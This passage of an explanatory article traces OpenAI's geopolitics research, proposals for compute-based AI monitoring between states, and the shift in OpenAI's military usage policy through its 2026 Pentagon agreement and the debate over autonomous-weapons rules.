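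Ten weeks later OpenAI published the workshop proceedings, in which Shoker and her co-authors called the "IAEA for AI" an "oft-used and potentially problematic analogy". Two of the workshop's small groups had raised it independently. The two documents do not flatly contradict each other, since the leaders were writing about future superintelligence and the workshop was about foundation models in general. Still, the company's own specialists in international security doubted a comparison that its chief executive had just used in public. They did not explain their doubts, and there is no record of how Altman or his colleagues responded.

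The workshop's participants proposed giving rewards, such as testing facilities and data, to states that accepted monitoring of their AI. This is much like the bargain in the nuclear treaty, which promises peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up the bomb and accept inspections.

This could appeal to a country with a small AI industry. The United States and China would gain much less, because they have their own data and large companies that can pay for testing. They would also expose far more to inspectors than a country with little to hide. The nuclear treaty avoided this problem by exempting the five recognized nuclear powers from the inspections that other members must accept. An AI agreement could hardly copy that exemption, because it would excuse the two countries whose race the agreement is meant to restrain.

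China would probably value chips more than data or anything else the United States could offer in exchange for monitoring, but the United States does not want to provide them. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September 2026. But the Commerce Department tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent described America's technological lead as its best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

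### The case for counting compute

Shoker also co-wrote a more hopeful paper about hardware, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). Published in February 2024, it argues that compute, the computing power used to train and run models, is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Shoker is listed with an OpenAI affiliation as the 13th of 19 authors, who appear in roughly descending order of contribution, and she is not one of the eight primary authors. According to a note in the paper, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an author's employer. The paper is therefore evidence of her involvement in the subject, but only weak evidence of her views or her team's.

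The argument depends on chips being physical objects. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can withhold chips, which is hard to do with an algorithm once it is public. Chips can also be counted, and their number and speed limit how much computing their owner can do. A few companies dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips and the lithography machines that print their circuits, so governments can intervene at a small number of points.

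Sastry and colleagues described several ways to use these properties. Cloud providers could report large training runs, an international registry could track who owns AI chips, and several parties could share control over whether a risky run goes ahead. They disagreed about which of these ideas, if any, were desirable. They warned that monitoring could invade privacy, leak commercial or strategic secrets, and concentrate power. They also accepted that a small, specialized model, such as one for military use, could be dangerous without needing much compute.

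### Illustration: the chips behind a large training run

Suppose that two countries agree to report every training run of at least 10²⁶ operations. Biden used this figure as a reporting threshold in a 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked. Suppose also that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when the paper appeared. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the number of chips is

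10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000.

If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, the site draws roughly 45 megawatts. An inspector could find a building like that from its electricity supply, and sales of the chips would leave records. A developer could instead use 8,000 chips for a year, which would be less conspicuous but slow.

Better algorithms cause more trouble. If a new training method is twice as efficient, the developer can get the same model from 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which takes 16,000 chips and falls below the reporting threshold. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. After two years at that rate, the same model would need an eighth of the original compute, or 4,000 chips. Faster chips create a separate problem because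 they reduce the number of machines an inspector should look for, even when the number of operations stays the same.

A fixed compute threshold would still catch many of the largest training runs, because leading developers usually spend efficiency gains on making better models. It would miss the growing number of developers who can reproduce capabilities that were dangerous two years earlier. Governments could lower the threshold every year, but they would then have to monitor more and more ordinary businesses, and Sastry and colleagues recommended leaving small-scale computing alone. The IAEA faces less of this problem because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little from year to year.

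The authors also warned that controls give countries a reason to build their own supply chains. Bessent's remarks in November 2026 fit that warning. He said China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it could buy under licence, while it tried to develop its own. He thought China was many years behind, however. If China succeeds, a chip registry will also depend on Chinese manufacturers' records, and the United States will have less to offer in return for them.

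## Military use and OpenAI's later security research, 2024–2026

While the Geopolitics Team studied how governments could limit the dangers of AI, OpenAI set its own limits in its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models. In just over two years, the company went from banning military use to agreeing to serve the Pentagon's classified systems.

### The end of the ban

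Shoker recalled in her 2026 essay that OpenAI prohibited all military use when she joined in 2021. By early January 2024 the policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. That month OpenAI dropped the words "military and warfare" without announcing the change, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Under the new rule, customers could not "use our service to harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons".

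OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted principles that everyday users could remember. He would not say whether the new rule still covered all military use. In a second message, he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The national security work explains the change better than readability does, because the deleted words were already some of the plainest on the page.

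Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the new wording would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not help develop weapons in the narrow sense. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written about military risks with OpenAI researchers, objected that the new wording put legality ahead of safety. The old ban had a weakness too, since in 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it.

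### Defence work and the drone-swarm trial

In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to add its models to the battlefield software of Anduril, a weapons maker, to help operators "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately", as Defense One (2024) reported. In June 2025, the month Shoker left, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with OpenAI for prototypes with combat and administrative uses.

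In January 2026, two Pentagon units opened a $100 million contest for software that lets a commander control a swarm of drones by voice. The Decoder reported that the six-month competition runs from software development to real-world tests. OpenAI was working with two of the competing companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Anonymous sources said OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. According to DroneDJ (2026), a spokesperson said OpenAI would ensure that its tools were used in line with its policies.

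Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal while arguing with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

### The Pentagon agreement

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later.

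OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, ruled out three uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, and directing "autonomous weapons systems". The contract wording on the same page is looser. It allows "all lawful purposes", and bars the military from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Read literally, the public promise rules out any use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons, while the contract would allow it under human supervision or wherever no rule requires human control.

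On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The announced amendment did not change the weapons clause.

### How much influence did Shoker have?

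Shoker was still at OpenAI for the 2024 rewrite and the Anduril deal, but left eight months before the Pentagon agreement. She wrote that she was "often tapped" for feedback on military usage policies. She does not say which drafts she saw, what she advised or whether anyone followed her advice, and no public document credits her with any of the wording. She put "feedback" in quotation marks, which may hint that the consultation had little influence, but she does not explain why.

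Shoker also says her essay draws only on public reporting, so her account of why executives prefer vague rules is an experienced observer's interpretation, offered without internal evidence.

### Vague rules and lawful purposes

Shoker argued that AI companies lack coherent policies on military use, and that vague, changeable rules preserve "optionality" for their leaders. An executive who has promised little can accept a new contract without publicly breaking a promise. Felix's refusal to say what the 2024 rule covered fits this account. A more innocent explanation is that one policy has to cover an enormous number of users and many unforeseen uses. But that does not explain why OpenAI was vague about the drone trial, a specific project on which it could have said what it allowed.

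She also argued that how well "all lawful purposes" protects people depends on the officials who interpret the law. She cited the Bush administration's legal memos on torture and the Obama administration's exclusion of certain civilians from its counts of drone-strike deaths, a practice she had studied for her doctorate. Some employees of AI companies had asked her whether the phrase was enough to prevent misuse. She told them that it depended, and that they had to decide whether they trusted their leaders to respond if something went wrong.

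OpenAI responds to such worries by saying that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change in the rules would not loosen it. It also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, whose anonymous contributors consulted an expert in national security law, questions these assurances. It points out that the general permission for lawful use has no date attached, and argues that courts would normally apply the law as it stood at the time of use.

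The published wording supports their doubts. It cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control mentions only "law, regulation, or Department policy". OpenAI released only an excerpt, so an unpublished clause may settle the matter.

This became a practical question on 5 June 2026, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (DefenseScoop, 2026). The same order required agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the order's policy (Small Wars Journal, 2026). This increases the risk for a company that insists on its own reading of a contract.

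### Can a model be judged apart from the weapon?

Shoker argued that the drone trial showed why a company cannot assess its model in isolation, writing that "the least AIish component of the AI weapons system is the trigger". Whether OpenAI's usage policy allowed the work depended on whether a voice tool in the chain from order to strike counts as helping to build a weapon. She compared OpenAI's assurance to Google's 2018 description of its object-recognition software as "non-offensive". The software was for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video.

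Shoker had finished the essay before she saw OpenAI's statement on the Pentagon deal, and then added a note about the word "direct". She expected OpenAI to accept the use of its models within an autonomous weapons system and to look for an exception that allowed it. The contract's phrase "independently direct" supports her prediction better than the phrase she quoted.

The Pentagon's definitions help show the difficulty. If a commander tells a swarm of drones to attack a particular column of tanks at a bridge, a person has chosen a specific group of targets, so the swarm is acting semi-autonomously under Directive 3000.09. If the commander instead orders it to attack any tank of a certain model, the swarm's software chooses the individual tanks, which makes the swarm an autonomous weapon. OpenAI's model turns the order into code in both cases. If it mistranslates the first order into the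 second, it changes what the drones attack, even though it has no authority over targets.

OpenAI could reply that a radio operator also passes on orders without picking the targets. That comparison is fair if the commander checks the translated order before the drones act on it, but much weaker if they act immediately.

The company's published defence of the Pentagon deal relies more on where its models run. They stay in the cloud, with OpenAI's safety filters and security-cleared staff, and OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. Astral Codex Ten replied that an AI in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can. Jamming and limited bandwidth would make continuous control difficult, but sending an occasional order to a swarm needs only a brief connection. According to Shoker, the drone trial also used OpenAI's open models,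 which anyone can download and run without the cloud safeguards.

A model can also contribute to an attack without being connected to a weapon. In *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*, Forlini (2026) cites a CNN report that the US military nearly targeted a Chinese ship because of a false, AI-generated intelligence report. She does not name the model's developer. Writing an intelligence report is not "directing" a weapon in any ordinary sense, so OpenAI's red line would probably not have prevented such a mistake.

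### What Directive 3000.09 allows

Shoker called Anthropic's demand "the status quo in American policy" and wrote that the policy was in the "Project Maven" memo, "aka DoD Directive 3000.09". These are two different documents. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and the memo that set up Project Maven in April 2017.

Her mistake about what the directive requires matters more. The directive says that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban fully autonomous ones. The Department of Defense's 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Some are exempt, including supervised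 systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in "cases of urgent military need".

Anthropic was therefore asking for more than Pentagon policy required. That disagreement is a simpler explanation for the dispute than Shoker's suggestion that the two sides might have agreed but talked past each other. She also suggested that the Pentagon took Anthropic's refusal as an affront to its authority, and there is better evidence for that. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting "to personally control the U.S military".

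Several critics think the directive constrains the military very little. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision kept the phrase about human judgment without clarifying it. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the clearer procedure was probably meant as "a green light to commanders and project managers". Astral Codex Ten objected that the institution that wants the weapon also decides what level of judgment is "appropriate". Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) was less severe and called for an update to definitions on which people still disagree.

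Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried about a hasty rewrite of the directive. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) credited it with rigorous procedures to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area and can be stopped. He asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if it shortened testing. The directive forbids very little outright, as its critics say, but its testing and review rules can still keep an unreliable weapon out of use. Amodei's main concern about current models was that they were unreliable.

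### Shoker's reading of Amodei

Shoker warned readers against treating Amodei as a hero. She understood him to be open to fully autonomous weapons without human supervision once the technology was reliable, and thought this position would be less restrictive than existing US policy.

Shoker was mostly right about Amodei's position. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI was not reliable enough to power them. She left out his other condition, that such weapons need oversight and "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". Her comparison with US policy is doubtful because the directive already allows weapons that choose their own targets. It would work only if Amodei meant removing human judgment even from the decision to launch, which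 is a possible reading of his phrase about taking humans "out of the loop entirely". Shoker hoped she had misunderstood him.

More broadly, she worried that a company's commitments can change as its models improve, based on criteria that outsiders cannot see. Amodei partly agreed. According to Fortune (2026), he said that private companies could not keep deciding these questions in the long term and that Congress should set the limits.

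Lastly, Shoker demanded clearer rules, which she thought companies owed to the public and their own employees. She argued that outsiders can see little of how AI models work, what defence agencies do or what happens in war zones, so civilians bear risks that nobody can properly examine. OpenAI partly met this demand by publishing some of its contract, but it explained much less about the technical safeguards its promises depend on. Military secrecy can justify withholding some of those details, though a company can list the uses it forbids without revealing any operation.

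### The 2026 paper on AI and international security

Three weeks before the Pentagon agreement, OpenAI published *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a research paper about AI's effects on relations between states. The paper aims to identify the technical questions that AI developers could help governments answer. It lists 18 interviewees, including former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, former national security adviser H. R. McMaster and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre. One of the 18 worked at OpenAI, and all had careers in American government or at American institutions.

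Many of them worried more about whether armed forces could adopt AI than about what it could do. Danzig compared an unprepared military to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Others feared that AI would leave less time for decisions and make war politically easier. None was confident of predicting what would happen. The paper does not give the interview questions or explain how the authors chose the interviewees, so it is better evidence of what worries senior American officials than of how widely they share each view.

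The authors list 12 open technical questions under three "pathways" and examine one from each in detail. Under the first pathway, deterrence, they ask how much AI will speed up military science. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress at the old rate by 2040. New American submarines, designed to serve for decades, might then lose their ability to hide before the last of them entered service. Participants in the 2023 workshop had raised a similar fear about submarines. In early 2026 the authors found little systematic evidence on how much AI accelerates science, and they called for large studies.

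The second pathway is the resources that make a country powerful. Here they ask whether a country with ten times as much computing power as its rival would make discoveries decisively faster. The answer affects the risk of war. Suppose a country that is behind in AI could attack its rival's data centres at a cost *C*, with a probability *p* of preventing a loss *L*. Attacking looks worthwhile only if

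*pL* > *C*.

If AI improves gradually, *L* is small and waiting makes sense. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, *L* is very large and even a risky attack may seem reasonable. The decision depends on the loss that the weaker country expects, so exaggerated claims about a new model could be dangerous. The Geopolitics Team had considered how publicity affects a race in its forecasts for GPT-4, but the 2026 paper does not discuss the effect of AI companies' announcements.

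The paper also suggests measuring how much AI output a country can sustain and how quickly it could redirect its computing power in an emergency. A registry that only counted chips would miss the second measure.

The third pathway is how well states understand their rivals, and the main question is whether AI will make secrets harder to keep. A capable model might infer a government's private deliberations from public information, or rediscover a secret technique without stealing it, as outside researchers did with public-key cryptography years after British intelligence invented it. AI could also help a country keep new secrets, because researchers in a small data centre might make a military discovery with few outward signs. Such discoveries would be a serious problem for the compute-based checks that Shoker and her co-authors discussed in 2024.

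### How the agenda changed

Like the earlier work of Shoker's team, the paper deals with races and with misjudgments that lead to war. It cites the same race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that OpenAI had cited for GPT-4. It also cites Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 report on confidence-building measures, but it doesn't mention Shoker or the 2023 workshop.

The Geopolitics Team had treated OpenAI as a participant in international politics and helped develop practical proposals. Pruet and colleagues mostly present AI companies as a source of technical knowledge for national leaders, and mention international agreements only briefly. They leave out narrow military uses such as the final stages of targeting, and do not discuss what OpenAI should refuse to do for an army.

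They also do not say whether the Geopolitics Team still exists. Sarah Yager, who became OpenAI's first human rights and responsible deployment lead in June 2026, now does some of the work closest to Shoker's. She concentrates on military use. Yager told a conference that she had brought in international experts to test how models respond to high-stakes questions, and that engineers then adjusted the models. "That had never been done before," she said, according to Forlini. The GPT-4 report had credited Shoker with testing that model on international humanitarian law three years earlier, so Yager may have meant that the combination of outside experts and immediate changes was new.
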